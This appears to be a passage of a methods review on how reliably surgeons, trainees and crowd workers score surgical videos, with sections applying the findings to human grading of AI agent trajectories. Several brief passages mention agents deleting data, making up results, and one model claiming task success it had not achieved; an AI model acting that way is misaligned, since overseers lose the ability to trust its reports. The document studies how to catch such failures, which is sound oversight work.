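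An older and broader review, *Reliability of Observational Assessment Methods for Outcome-based Assessment of Surgical Skill* (Groenier, Brummer and colleagues, 2020), collected 491 estimates of agreement from 247 papers published up to 2016, most of them on simulated operations. The pooled kappa was 0.78 and the pooled percent agreement was 84%. However, only 14 papers reported enough detail to enter these averages, and papers that report their statistics carefully may also have trained their reviewers carefully. About half of the estimates for rating scales were correlations or Cronbach's alphas, which don't detect whether one reviewer is stricter than another. Groenier and colleagues want a reliability of at least 0.90 for decisions such as whether a surgeon keeps a licence, but none of the kappas or percent agreements for rating scales reached that level.

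Results for robot-assisted surgery are similar. Boal, Anastasiou and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of objective tools and artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*, found that most studies measuring agreement between reviewers on the GEARS scale reported strong or excellent agreement, while a few reported poor agreement. They concluded that the available tools need more testing before anyone uses them to accredit surgeons.

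### The same figures for one reviewer

Reviews like these have to combine reliability figures for single reviewers with figures for whole panels. Four studies show how much this matters:

- Kramp, van Det and colleagues (2015), in *Validity, reliability and support for implementation of independence-scaled procedural assessment*, had seven surgeons and three senior trainees score gallbladder removals by three trainees.
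- Grüter, Daams and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety*, had one surgeon and one trainee score each of 283 full-length gallbladder removals. They scored a single safety check, in which the operating surgeon clears away enough tissue to be sure of what is about to be cut.
- Sanmoto, Kawami and colleagues (2025), in *Error-based assessment of technical performance in pediatric laparoscopic inguinal hernia repair*, had two surgeons count technical errors in 25 hernia repairs on children.
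- *Development of a new valid and reliable microsurgical skill assessment scale* (2018) had 21 eye surgeons score eight videos of stitches in a cornea.

The last column below uses the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of one reviewer's score.

| Study | What reviewers scored | Published ICC | ICC for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramp and colleagues | General skill (OSATS) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
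| Kramp and colleagues | Steps of the operation | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Grüter, Daams and colleagues | One safety check | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Sanmoto and colleagues | Total errors | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| *Development of a new scale* | Use of the microscope | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| *Development of a new scale* | Depth of the stitches | 0.86 | 0.23 |

The eye surgeons' figures change the most. Their published confidence intervals suggest that the figures are for the average rating of all 21 reviewers, so a teaching hospital with one reviewer could expect a figure well below 0.86 for stitch depth.

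Single-question scales have low reliability even before any conversion. In *How Reliable are Single-Question Workplace-Based Assessments in Surgery?* (2024), nine faculty members rated videos of trainees, and the ICCs for agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.47. If those figures describe one reviewer, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take five to nine reviewers per video.

Individual scores can differ widely even when the ICC is respectable. Kramp and colleagues report an ICC of 0.74 for one reviewer using the GOALS scale, yet different reviewers gave the most experienced of their three trainees from 35% to 100% of the available points for the same operation.

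The safety check is the closest of these judgements to an outcome grade, because only a total of 5 or 6 points out of 6 counts as satisfactory. The surgeon and the trainee gave the same verdict on 71% of the videos, and the published counts imply a kappa of about 0.42. The surgeon passed 52 operations that the trainee failed, and failed 30 that the trainee passed. The data can't establish that trainees assess the check as well as surgeons can, as Grüter, Daams and colleagues conclude, because no two surgeons scored the same video. There is therefore no rate of agreement between surgeons to compare with the 71%.

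### General scales and procedure-specific forms

Reviewers may agree better on a form that lists the steps of one operation than on one that rates general qualities such as "flow". *Implementation and validation of a competency assessment tool for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (2022) provides some evidence for this. It compared a reviewer in the operating room with two others who watched the videos. Across 27 items, the ICCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.83, and the two lowest were both for items on OSATS, the general form. One video reviewer was also stricter than the other on OSATS, with an average of 3.75 compared with 4.26, but the two did not differ significantly on the form for gallbladder removal.

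Kramp and colleagues found the same ordering, with 0.84 for their procedure-specific form against 0.78 and 0.74 for the two general scales. They used only three videos, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Their form also scored each step by how much help the trainee needed, and the videos had subtitles showing when the supervisor gave advice or took over an instrument. Reviewers may have agreed partly because they could all see from the subtitles what the supervisor had thought. Kramp and colleagues considered this and found no sign of it in the scores of six scrub nurses, who also rated the videos.

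Even with the steps listed, some were hard to judge. Agreement was 0.90 on clipping and cutting the duct and artery, but only 0.50 on the dissection before it, which is the hardest part of the operation. Kramp and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have focused on different aspects of a difficult step, in which case their different scores could all be reasonable.

Agreement seems to depend more on how definite the rated item is than on the type of form. In the pilot study *Video Based Assessment of Operative Competency in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2025), the ICC was 0.96 for the time the surgeon took to reach the safety check and 0.89 for whether the gallbladder was torn during dissection. It was 0.58 for the number of times the surgeon grasped one part of the gallbladder, which is easy to define but easy to miscount. It was 0.47 for "redundant" instrument movements, which reviewers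 have to interpret as well as count.

Agreement on yes-or-no items needs extra caution. *Global assessment of surgical skills GASS* (2023) had four surgeons score 30 consecutive stomach-bypass operations on six items, then reduced the scores to "safe" or "unsafe". Agreement ranged from 0.88 to 1.00 on Gwet's AC2, a statistic related to AC1 that also stays high when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Consecutive operations at a working hospital are presumably mostly safe, so the result is weak evidence of whether these surgeons would agree on the unsafe ones. The 85% to 96% agreement that Boal and colleagues report for step-by-step checklists has a similar weakness because it isn't corrected for chance.

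### Counting errors, and what it costs

Some reviewers mark every error they see instead of rating their overall impression. In *Deep learning prediction of error and skill in robotic prostatectomy suturing* (Sirajudeen, Boal and colleagues, 2024), reviewers did this for 54 clips of surgeons stitching a bundle of veins during robot-assisted prostate removal. They went through the video frame by frame with a list of possible errors, such as a needle out of view or a repeated attempt, and noted when each one started and ended.

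They marked 2,507 errors in 266 minutes of video, or about one every six seconds. The work took one reviewer an estimated 100 hours, or more than 22 hours for each hour of video, including the time spent scoring each clip on two general scales. Because reviewing took so long, a second reviewer covered only 20 of the clips.

On those 20 clips, the two reviewers' error counts had a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for their OSATS scores and 0.70 for their modified GEARS scores. But the reviewers differed in how readily they called something an error, which correlation doesn't measure. Their counts differed by an average of 5.9 per clip, out of about 46, which was above the limit of 5 that the researchers had set.

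The number of errors also depends on how small a slip the method counts. Sirajudeen and colleagues found 46 errors per clip, which they contrast with an earlier study's median of 5 in a whole operation. Sanmoto and colleagues' reviewers marked about one error every two minutes. Readers therefore can't use error counts to compare surgeons across these studies.

Two reviewers can also reach nearly the same total without finding the same errors. Sanmoto and colleagues' two surgeons counted 267 and 278 errors in total, and the ICC for their totals per operation was excellent. For errors in stitching, they counted 6 and 7 across all 25 operations, yet the ICC was 0.11 because their counts for individual operations hardly matched. That coefficient is unstable with so few errors, but the near-identical totals are not evidence of agreement. The surgeons also explained errors differently. When an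 instrument slipped or caught while grasping tissue, one surgeon most often blamed too much force or distance, and the other its angle.

These coefficients compare the number of errors per recording. They don't measure whether both reviewers marked the same moment, which someone looking for the root cause of a failure needs to know.

### Why mixing beginners and experts raises agreement

Because the ICC depends on how much the performances differ, researchers can raise it without improving the reviewers at all.

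Suppose that a reviewer's random errors on the 35-point OSATS form have a standard deviation of 3 points, and that a group of experienced surgeons have true scores with a standard deviation of 2. The ICC is 4 / (4 + 9) = 0.31. Then add an equal number of beginners, whose true scores have the same standard deviation but average 12 points lower. The gap between the two groups adds 36 to the variance of the true scores, and the ICC rises to 40 / (40 + 9) = 0.82. The reviewers' errors are as large as before, and they are no better at ranking the experienced surgeons. The ICC is higher because they can tell beginners from experienced surgeons, which is rarely what a hospital needs to know.

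In 48% of the papers that Groenier and colleagues reviewed, the sample mixed performers with different levels of experience. Kramp and colleagues' trainees had done 3, 9 and 27 gallbladder removals. On both general scales, the surgical reviewers' scores clearly separated the trainee who had done 3 from the one who had done 9, but the difference between the trainees who had done 9 and 27 was not statistically significant.

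*Simulation-based assessment of robotic cardiac surgery skills* compares three practice tasks scored on the same scales. Differences between participants accounted for 47% of the variance in scores when they closed an opening in the heart, 27% when they placed stitches in a heart valve, and only 4% when they freed an artery from the chest wall. Differences in the reviewers' strictness accounted for 21% to 34%. On the artery task, either the participants were about equally good or the scales didn't capture how they differed. Either way, the artery scores are nearly useless for ranking participants, even though the same scales worked reasonably well for the heart-opening task.

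The reviewers in Sirajudeen and colleagues' study first practised on videos of simulated stitching, where the correlation between their OSATS scores was 0.95. It fell to 0.78 on the real operations, which mostly involved highly skilled surgeons with similar scores. The narrower range of skill probably explains only part of the drop, because the two figures are different types of correlation and real tissue is harder to judge than a practice model. When the researchers pooled the two sets of videos, the correlation rose to 0.89.

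### Training and clearer descriptions

A common explanation for poor agreement is that reviewers interpret the scale differently. Kramp and colleagues point out that the general scales use words such as "frequently" and "unnecessary", and give no description for scores of 2 and 4. The remedy is to anchor each score by describing the performance required to earn it.

The form for the gallbladder safety check does this well. For example, reviewers give 2 points for one criterion only if they can immediately see about the bottom third of the surface where the gallbladder was attached to the liver. Agreement was still modest. The two-reviewer ICC was 0.72 for whether two separate structures were visible entering the gallbladder, but 0.50 for whether the area around them was clear of tissue, perhaps because clearing tissue is more a matter of degree. Grüter, Daams and colleagues did not train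 their reviewers to use the form and suspect that this lowered agreement.

Without training in how to rate, even experienced surgeons may not share a standard. *Framing our Expectations* (2024) showed 33 surgeons and trainees four short videos, each made to show a particular level of readiness to operate independently. Neither the surgeons nor the trainees readily identified the intended levels.

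Training reviewers is a popular way to improve agreement, but the evidence that it works is limited. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) found only 14 prospective studies of whether training improves doctors' ratings of trainees. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, a randomised trial, one group of reviewers worked through examples to learn a common standard before scoring trainees' stitching and knot-tying on four forms. Training had no significant effect, and reliability stayed below 0.80. The trend favoured training and the confidence intervals were wide, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The general scale was the most reliable of the four forms, which is evidence against a simple rule that specific forms are better.

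More intensive training may improve agreement, although its effect is hard to separate from that of selecting reviewers who can agree. For *Intraoperative robotic-assisted low anterior rectal resection performance assessment* (2022), two bowel surgeons spent eight hours in online meetings about the scoring rules. They then scored practice videos separately until they consistently agreed on at least 80% of the items, before scoring the study's videos. Researchers can use this procedure to find out before a study begins whether their reviewers can agree, but it doesn't show that eight hours would be enough for other people.

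The reviewers in many of these studies also helped run them. Sanmoto and colleagues' two reviewers were among the paper's authors, and they had agreed on how to interpret the error categories by discussing five videos together. Outsiders with only the written form might agree much less. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* (2026) tested a 69-item checklist on setting up a surgical robot more strictly. It used two trainers who had no part in the study or in writing the checklist, and gave them the same calibration session as the original reviewer.

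### Careless reviewers and third opinions

Scoring long videos is tedious, and some reviewers stop trying. Kramp and colleagues told their reviewers to expect about two and a half hours of work and rewarded those who finished with wine worth about $85. One reviewer still gave the same score to every item on four of the nine forms, so the researchers excluded that person's scores. No other reviewer did this on more than two forms.

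The check is easy to run, but a reviewer who skips most of the video could pass by varying the scores a little, and an honest reviewer could fail by giving straight fives to an excellent operation. Removing reviewers also tends to raise the published agreement, so researchers should fix the rule for removal before they look at the scores.

A second review of a random sample can catch more mistakes because it includes recordings in which the first reviewer saw nothing wrong. In *Added value of 3D-vision during robotic pancreatoduodenectomy anastomoses in biotissue (LAEBOT 3D2D)*, one reviewer scored all the recordings, and a second scored 20 that a computer picked at random. This takes much less work than scoring every recording twice.

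Other teams ask for another opinion only when a score is alarming. *Development and application of quality assurance methods for interventions* (Blencowe, King and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule in ROMIO, a British trial of two ways to remove a cancerous gullet. Surgeons submitted videos before joining, and the plan was for two assessors to score each video from 1 to 5 on six qualities. If either gave a 1 for technical safety, a third would review the video.

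This happened once among the 62 usable videos. One assessor gave a 1 for safety and the other gave a 3, the level expected of a consultant. A third, more experienced assessor also gave a 3, and after a discussion the team took no further action. The extra review did not produce agreement about the operation, since the three scores for respect for tissue were 1, 2 and 4.

A rule like this makes sense when missing a dangerous performance is worse than raising a false alarm. If each assessor notices 70% of dangerous operations and they err independently, one assessor misses 30% of them, but both miss only 9%. Averaging the two scores would lose much of this benefit, because a 1 and a 5 average out to an acceptable 3. The gain requires two assessors, but in ROMIO 32 of the 62 videos had only one. The threshold was also strict enough that none of the five 2s among the 96 safety scores triggered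 a third review, although a 2 is below the expected level.

### What carries over to agent trajectories

The escalation rule applies most directly to reviewing agent runs. A company could send a run to a third reviewer whenever either of the first two reports that the agent deleted data or made up a result. It should also send a random sample of the runs that nobody flagged, since the rule doesn't catch problems that both reviewers miss.

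Definite questions should also have an advantage in grading agents. Asking whether the agent ran the tests after its last change is like measuring the time to reach the safety check, while asking whether it worked efficiently is like counting redundant movements. Full forms written for one procedure are harder to copy. Surgeons remove gallbladders in much the same sequence every time, so a panel can agree on the steps once and reuse the form for years. A similar form might work for routine agent tasks such as fixing a software bug, but probably not for a one-off market report.

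Error marking may work better on trajectories than on video because trajectory steps are numbered, so researchers can check whether two reviewers marked the same steps instead of comparing totals. The figure of 22 hours of work per hour of video isn't a good estimate for trajectories, because it reflects frame-by-frame viewing of surgery.

The surgeons' coefficients don't transfer to agent trajectories either, because they depend on the range of skill in each study. A dataset that mixes runs from a weak agent and a strong one can produce high agreement on quality scores for the same reason that a mix of beginners and consultants does. Researchers who want to know whether reviewers can distinguish between good runs should calculate agreement separately for each agent.

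## Whether untrained crowds can stand in for surgeons

Surgeons have little time to score videos, so researchers have tried paying untrained people online to do it. A crowd's average scores rank performers in nearly the same order as surgeons' scores on simple exercises, but the two rankings can be almost unrelated on complex operations. Even when the crowd ranks performers correctly, it often scores the weakest too generously, and those are the performers a hospital most needs to identify.

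### How crowd assessment works

The best-known service is C-SATS, short for Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills, which grew out of research at the University of Washington. *Crowd sourcing in surgery* (Robinson and Vargas, 2015) describes how it worked at the time. A surgeon uploaded an unedited video, the company helped choose a ten-minute segment, and panels of reviewers scored it on a global rating scale such as GOALS or GEARS. A statistical model then combined the scores. The service cost $100 per video. The company also offered its scores to hospitals deciding whom to hire and which procedures to let them perform.

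For *Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills*, Holst, Kowalewski and colleagues (2015) recruited 600 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They accepted only people who had completed at least 100 tasks with an approval rate above 95%, then screened them with two questions. One asked workers to watch side-by-side videos of two surgeons moving blocks and pick the more skilful surgeon, and the other checked that they were paying attention. The researchers paid everyone $0.75 per video but discarded the scores of the 113 workers who failed either question.

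Later studies added a training video and settled on at least 30 workers per clip, based on an early estimate that 30 scores would give the crowd's average to within about a point. Holst and colleagues had 35 to 46 valid scores per video, but their margins of error were mostly a little wider than that.

C-SATS has since changed its methods. A Johnson & Johnson announcement described the service's reviewers as expert surgeons and trained reviewers (Training Industry, 2018). Recent C-SATS results may therefore be weaker evidence about untrained crowds than the early ones.

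### Where crowds have matched surgeons

The most favourable results come from exercises on models instead of patients. White, Kowalewski and colleagues (2015), in *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skill*, filmed 49 surgeons doing two robotic exercises and had 30 crowd workers and three expert surgeons score each video. Cronbach's alpha between the crowd's averages and the experts' was 0.84 for one exercise and 0.92 for the other. A conference report, *Crowd sourced assessment of technical skills* (2014), tested whether crowds could tell passes from failures on basic keyhole exercises. The crowd would score a performance that the experts had passed higher than one they had failed about 97% of the time.

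*Crowdsourced assessment of surgical skills* (2022) reviewed 32 studies and found generally moderate to very strong correlations between crowds and experts, mostly above 0.7. Six studies found a questionable correlation or no significant one. It concluded that crowds can give accurate feedback, even on live surgery, but it relied heavily on correlations and Cronbach's alphas, which don't measure differences in how strictly raters score.

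Crowd scores can correlate closely with expert scores and still be much higher. In a study by Holst and colleagues, twelve surgeons, from novices to senior staff, used a robot to stitch a pig's bladder closed. The crowd's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with those of seven experts, and Cronbach's alpha was 0.93. But the crowd gave an average of 19.1 points out of 25, while the experts gave 15.4. The gap was largest for the worst performance, which got 15.5 from the crowd and 9.0 from the experts. The ICC for agreement, calculated from the published averages, is only about 0.48. With a pass mark of 15, the experts would fail four of the twelve surgeons and the crowd would fail none.

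Three of the paper's authors later held shares in C-SATS, though they say they collected the data before the company existed. They acknowledge that their surgeons varied so much in skill that laypeople may have found the differences easy to see.

### Smaller differences in skill

Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023), three of whom had also written the 2022 review, set a harder test in *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*. They used 45 five-minute clips of surgeons removing a prostate on a simulator. The novices were trainee urologists who had assisted at such operations, so they resembled the people a hospital would need to assess.

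Two experts could distinguish the novices from the experienced surgeons, but the 149 laypeople could do so on only one of three parts of the operation. After each clip, the researchers also asked the laypeople whether they would trust the doctor to operate on them. The laypeople said yes for 49% of the novices' clips and 52% of the experienced surgeons' clips. Those with a healthcare background gave scores that were, on average, slightly further from the experts' scores than other laypeople's were.

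This crowd was made up of unpaid Danish volunteers who got written explanations but no practice, so it may have been weaker than a screened one. But C-SATS did little better in *Evaluating the evaluators* (Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues, 2025), for which 48 surgeons submitted 70 videos of robotic gallbladder removals and hernia repairs. Trainees averaged 20.21 points and practising surgeons 20.25 on gallbladder removals, and 20.45 and 20.46 on hernia repairs. Scores rose with the number of operations a surgeon had done, but not among the trainees. The surgeons chose which videos to submit, so they may have left out some bad performances. C-SATS told the researchers that its reviewers' reliability was above 0.9 but did not disclose the data.

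### The esophagectomy study

*Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy* (Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues, 2023) tested crowds on one of the most difficult keyhole operations, the removal of a cancerous gullet. The study used eight operations, which averaged 3.5 hours. One clip of up to ten minutes was cut from each operation's eight phases, giving 64 clips. Two experts and at least 30 C-SATS workers scored every clip on four GOALS items. The same two experts then watched each operation in full and scored it on a form written for this procedure.

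The crowd delivered 1,984 scores in less than two days. The nine experts took three and a half months, but they had about 51 hours of full-length video to watch in addition to 21 hours of clips.

The crowd's scores had little to do with the experts':

| What they scored | ICC between crowd and experts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Depth perception | 0.09 | −0.49 to 0.49 |
| Coordination of the two hands | 0.23 | −0.26 to 0.53 |
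| Efficiency | 0.19 | −0.33 to 0.51 |
| Tissue handling | −0.08 | −0.77 to 0.34 |
| Whole clip | 0.18 | −0.35 to 0.50 |
| Whole operation | 0.42 | −1.63 to 0.88 |

The figure for whole operations looks better than the others, but it comes from only eight operations, and its interval is too wide to tell us much. The two groups' rankings of the operations by total score matched only on which was worst.

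Both groups gave clips an average score of 14.34 out of 20, but the experts' scores ranged from 7.5 to 19.5 and the crowd's only from 12.8 to 15.6. Averaging 31 people instead of two would narrow the range somewhat. But the crowd also often gave middling scores to clips that the experts scored as very good or very bad, which is what would happen if most workers couldn't tell good clips from bad ones.

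The experts' scores do not appear to have been mostly noise, which could also have produced a low ICC. Their totals for the clips had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores for the full operations, compared with 0.19 for the crowd's totals. The 0.76 is probably somewhat inflated, because the same experts scored both the clips and the full videos, and a strict pair of experts would give both low scores. The experts also gave lower scores to operations in which the patient lost more blood, with a correlation of −0.81, compared with −0.39 for the crowd. Neither group's scores were related to how many of these operations the surgical team had done.

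Ketel and colleagues suspect the operation is too technical for laypeople to assess. They also concede that the workers' training was weak, because it compared a good and a bad surgeon on a practice model and showed no gullet operations.

### When the experts disagree with each other

In *Crowdsourced Assessment of Ureteroscopy with Laser Lithotripsy Video Feed* (Conti, Brubaker and colleagues, 2018), five specialists and 487 crowd workers scored videos of 30 procedures in which trainees handled the scope. The procedure involves passing a thin flexible scope up into the kidney and breaking up stones with a laser. The specialists' scores were mostly noise, with an ICC below 0.30 on every item and below 0.001 overall. The crowd's scores matched the specialists' on only one item, stone retrieval, with a correlation of 0.60. The crowd gave lower scores to more senior trainees.

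It would be wrong to conclude from this that the crowd failed, because there was nothing sound to compare it with. If a crowd and a panel of experts measure the same quality, the correlation we should expect between their averages is

expected correlation = √(reliability of the crowd's average × reliability of the experts' average)

If one specialist's ratings have an ICC of 0.001, the average of five specialists' ratings has a reliability of about 0.005. Even a perfect crowd's ratings would then have an expected correlation of only about 0.07 with that average.

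Moderate disagreement among experts is much less of a problem. *Crowdsourcing Assessment of Surgeon Dissection of Renal Artery and Vein* (Powers, Boonjindasup and colleagues, 2015) used 14 ten-minute clips of kidney operations on patients. Three experts scored them with an ICC of only 0.38, even after the researchers had dropped two others who failed a calibration test. If that figure is for one expert, the average of three has a reliability of 0.65, and a perfect crowd's scores could be expected to correlate with that average at about 0.80. The actual crowd's correlation was 0.82, about as high as anyone could have achieved on this test, though the clips came from only five surgeons, who ranged widely in experience.

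When experts disagree, researchers need another standard. Seniority is a poor measure of skill, and senior trainees may also get harder cases, which would explain why the crowd scored them lower. A clear outcome is a better standard when there is one. The crowd and the specialists agreed on stone retrieval, perhaps because viewers can see whether it succeeds, although one significant result among several items could be luck.

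Sometimes experts disagree because they hold different views of what good work is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) argues that this happens when certified mental health professionals judge AI responses, because they apply coherent but conflicting clinical philosophies. A crowd can't match the experts' consensus when they have none, so researchers would first have to decide whose standard to apply.

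### What averaging removes and what it leaves

A worker's score can be wrong for reasons peculiar to that worker, such as a careless click or a strict temperament. It can also be wrong for a reason that nearly all the workers share, such as not knowing what healthy tissue looks like. If individual errors are independent,

error variance of the average = variance of shared error + variance of individual error / number of workers

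Adding workers reduces only the random error in their average score. On the worst pig operation, 46 workers gave an average of 15.5, with a margin of error of 1.3 points, while the experts' average was 9.0. Quadrupling the crowd would halve the margin, but its average would presumably stay near 15.5. The rule of 30 workers per clip likewise makes the average precise without ensuring that it is correct.

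Majority votes can make shared errors worse. If each of 31 workers independently has a 60% chance of giving the right verdict, the majority is right about 87% of the time. If the recording is misleading and each worker has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 13% of the time, which is worse than a single worker.

Researchers can correct a crowd's shared error if it is consistent. Paley, Grove and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourced Assessment of Surgical Skill Proficiency in Cataract Surgery*, had more than 300 workers and five experts score eye operations. The crowd's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.865 but were consistently too high for trainees. The researchers derived a formula that predicts the expert score from the crowd's score and the length of the operation. It explained 92% of the variance in the experts' scores, and 80% on a separate set of videos.

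Much of the predictive power came from the length of the operation, though. Length alone had a correlation of −0.927 with the experts' scores, so it predicted them better than the 300 people did. A formula wouldn't correct the gullet scores either, because the crowd didn't get their order right.

Teaching workers what to look for directly addresses their lack of knowledge. Deal, Stefanidis and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of crowd-sourced assessment of the critical view of safety*, gave workers a tutorial on the safety check in gallbladder removal, then showed them videos of no more than a minute that ended as the surgeon cut or clipped something. The workers' scores correlated at 0.89 with those of five experts. Sixteen surgeons received top marks for general skill from both groups but had done the safety check inadequately on average, a danger that the general skill ratings missed.

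Even so, the crowd's verdicts could not have replaced the experts'. According to *Concordance between crowd workers and faculty experts*, a conference report on the same experiment, the experts rated 12.5% of the videos satisfactory and the crowd rated none satisfactory. This time the crowd was too strict at the pass mark. To use crowd scores for pass-or-fail decisions, a hospital would have to set a separate pass mark for the crowd, using videos that experts had already graded.

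Broad judgements are harder to teach. In *Crowd-Sourced and Attending Assessment of General Surgery Resident Operative Performance*, Deal, Scully and colleagues (2020) asked supervising surgeons and a crowd to give trainees' operations a technical score and an overall performance rating. For keyhole operations, the correlation between the two scores was 0.93 for the surgeons and −0.06 for the crowd. The surgeons had been in the room, and a general impression of the trainee may have influenced both their scores, but the crowd's overall ratings evidently reflected something other than technical skill.

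### What a crowd costs

Crowds are cheap because each worker is paid very little, but they need far more human time than experts do. In the gullet study, the workers watched more than 330 hours of clips to do what the experts did in 21. A crowd of that size saves money only if an expert's hour costs more than about 16 times as much as a worker's.

A crowd can cost less than surgeons. Powers and colleagues cite an estimate that three surgeons would cost $75 to $126 for one ten-minute video, while workers typically get $0.50 to $1.00 each, or $15 to $30 for a crowd of 30. The customer may not see that saving, since C-SATS's price of $100 was in the same range as the surgeons' fees, but clearly got ratings faster.

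Crowds compare less favourably on cost when they grade AI agents. Suppose workers get $8 an hour and a software engineer costs $100 an hour. For each hour of reading, 31 workers would cost $248 and two engineers would cost $200, even before the cost of screening and training the crowd. Crowds also depend on short extracts. Having 31 people read a whole trajectory of several hundred steps would be wasteful, and many of them would probably skim it.

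Careful grading by a small group also takes a lot of time. For *OSReward* (2026), a test of automatic judges for computer-use agents, three annotators labelled every run, and two senior reviewers discussed each run on which the three disagreed. The work took about 800 hours. This approach still makes better use of specialists than having them read every run, but like the surgeons' rule for third opinions, it misses any mistake that all the first reviewers share.

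### Non-experts grading agents' work

The most direct evidence comes from *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), which showed crowd workers pairs of web-browsing agents attempting the same task, with a log and an animation of each run, and asked which had done better or whether they had tied. Workers took 57 seconds on average and agreed with each other 57.6% of the time. With three possible answers, chance agreement is at least a third, so kappa is at most about 0.36. Removing ties raised agreement to 83%. Workers seem to agree fairly well on which agent is better when they see a clear difference, but to disagree about how large a difference must be to not count as a tie.

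Less than a minute is not long enough to read two runs closely, so the workers may have relied on how each run appeared to end. In an earlier round of votes on 109 tasks, the top-rated agent used DeepSeek-R1, the only one of five models that couldn't process screenshots. In a separate test on the BBC's website, DeepSeek-R1 never detected the privacy banner covering part of the page, yet it reported its tasks complete more often than any other model. Voters may have favored the agent because it claimed success so readily, but the two tests used different tasks, so this is only a suspicion.

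The problem in the kidney-stone study also arises in specialist work. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested an add-on from their own company that gives agents instructions for medical research. Non-experts with some biomedical background and two experts scored 21 analyses of lung-cancer data. For one model, the non-experts rated the work 1.68 points higher on a 7-point scale with the add-on, but the experts saw no improvement. The researchers suggest that the add-on made the work more readable without fixing its methods. That is plausible, but the comparison rests on three outputs, and the experts agreed poorly with each other on overall quality (ICC −0.15).

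Crowds also have to compete with language models. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 workers rated AI assistants' replies, which are much shorter than trajectories. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32 between one worker and the average of the others, and 0.58 between OpenAI's o3 model and the workers' average. The researchers read the cases where o3 and the workers differed and tended to side with o3. Newer models are considerably stronger, so a company that needs many quick, non-specialist grades now has little reason to hire a crowd for all of them, though it still needs some human grades to check the model against.

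### Which questions to give a crowd

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) draws the line at domain knowledge: crowds can label simple images but can't judge whether health advice is clinically appropriate. The surgical studies suggest a slightly different line. Workers did well on the gallbladder check, which is a specialist matter, because the evidence was on the screen and a tutorial could explain it. For trajectories, that suggests the following division, which researchers would still need to test:

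| Question about a run | Who should grade it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the booking show the date that the user asked for? | Crowd | Both dates fit on one screen |
| Which of two travel plans is easier to follow? | Crowd | Ordinary readers are the intended users |
| Did the agent run the tests after its last change? | Crowd, after a tutorial | Workers can learn what a test run looks like |
| Did the agent choose a suitable statistical method? | Specialist | A short tutorial can't teach this |
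| Which step caused the failure? | Specialist | The reviewer has to follow the whole run and know which errors the agent repaired |

The museum's heating bills are a borderline case. Anyone can understand that a bill labelled "Jan–Feb" covers two months. Workers who saw only the final report would probably pass the run. Most would probably catch the mistake if they saw the row labels beside the agent's plan and had to say how many months each bill covers. But someone has to think of that question first, and whoever does has already found most of the error. Crowds are therefore most useful for routine tasks, where a specialist can write the questions once and reuse them on thousands of runs.

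A company can cheaply test whether a crowd can grade well enough by mixing in runs that specialists have already graded. These should resemble the runs that the crowd will grade and include failures that look like successes. The block-moving test that Holst and colleagues used would have admitted many people who can spot a clumsy surgeon but don't know what a good gullet operation looks like.

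## How well people agree on AI agent trajectories

People agree fairly well on whether an agent completed its task, and less well on which of its steps were wrong. Published agreement on which step caused a failure ranges from 40% to 91%, partly because some runs are harder to judge than others and partly because of how researchers handled runs on which annotators couldn't agree.

### Whether the task succeeded

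*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* gives the most detailed figures on outcome grades. Ten graduate students in AI graded agents that ran errands on a simulated office computer with its own email, banking and shopping sites. Each task had a list of pass-or-fail criteria, about 18 on average, and a run passed only if it met all of them. The students read the full action history and the screenshots. They were told not to give credit for anything that appeared only in the agent's closing message.

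For three of the six agents, a second student separately graded 30% of the runs. Kappa ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, and raw agreement from 89.2% to 98.6%. The F1 scores, which ranged from 0.85 to 0.89, are easier to interpret because here they amount to the share of one student's passes that the other student also passed. Even for the agent with 98.6% agreement, which failed nearly every run, one student failed about one in eight of the runs that the other passed.

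These three agents were also the weakest of the six, and weak agents can fail in obvious ways. One of them treated an idle terminal as if a command were still running and waited 96 times in a row. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks, and its failures were probably subtler, but the study did not double-grade its runs.

The paper's main text gives the same agreement figures when describing how the students isolated the root cause of each failure. These figures only measure agreement on completion, so they aren't evidence that the students agreed on root causes.

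Rahman and colleagues asked two annotators whether each run contained any mistake. This differs from asking whether the run succeeded, because an agent can make a mistake and still succeed. Kappa was again 0.77.

There is much less evidence on how reliably reviewers grade degrees of quality, and it is less encouraging. A single reviewer's score was not very reliable for either the automated research runs or the lung-cancer analyses.

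### Which steps were wrong

For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three computer-science undergraduates mark every wrong step in 50 failed runs, which contained 1,373 steps. The students could mark a step only if it conflicted with something specific, such as a task constraint or an earlier tool output, and they had to write down the evidence. They also had to judge what the agent had written, without using their own knowledge of the task to fill in missing reasoning.

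Even with these rules, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.538. The researchers counted a step as wrong only if all three students had marked it, which left 381 errors, or 7.6 per run. These figures imply that the students split two to one on about a third of all steps, or roughly 450 steps, which is more than the number of errors on the final list. If the researchers had accepted every step that at least one student marked, the average would have been about 17 errors per run. Readers should therefore check how studies combine their annotators' marks before comparing error counts.

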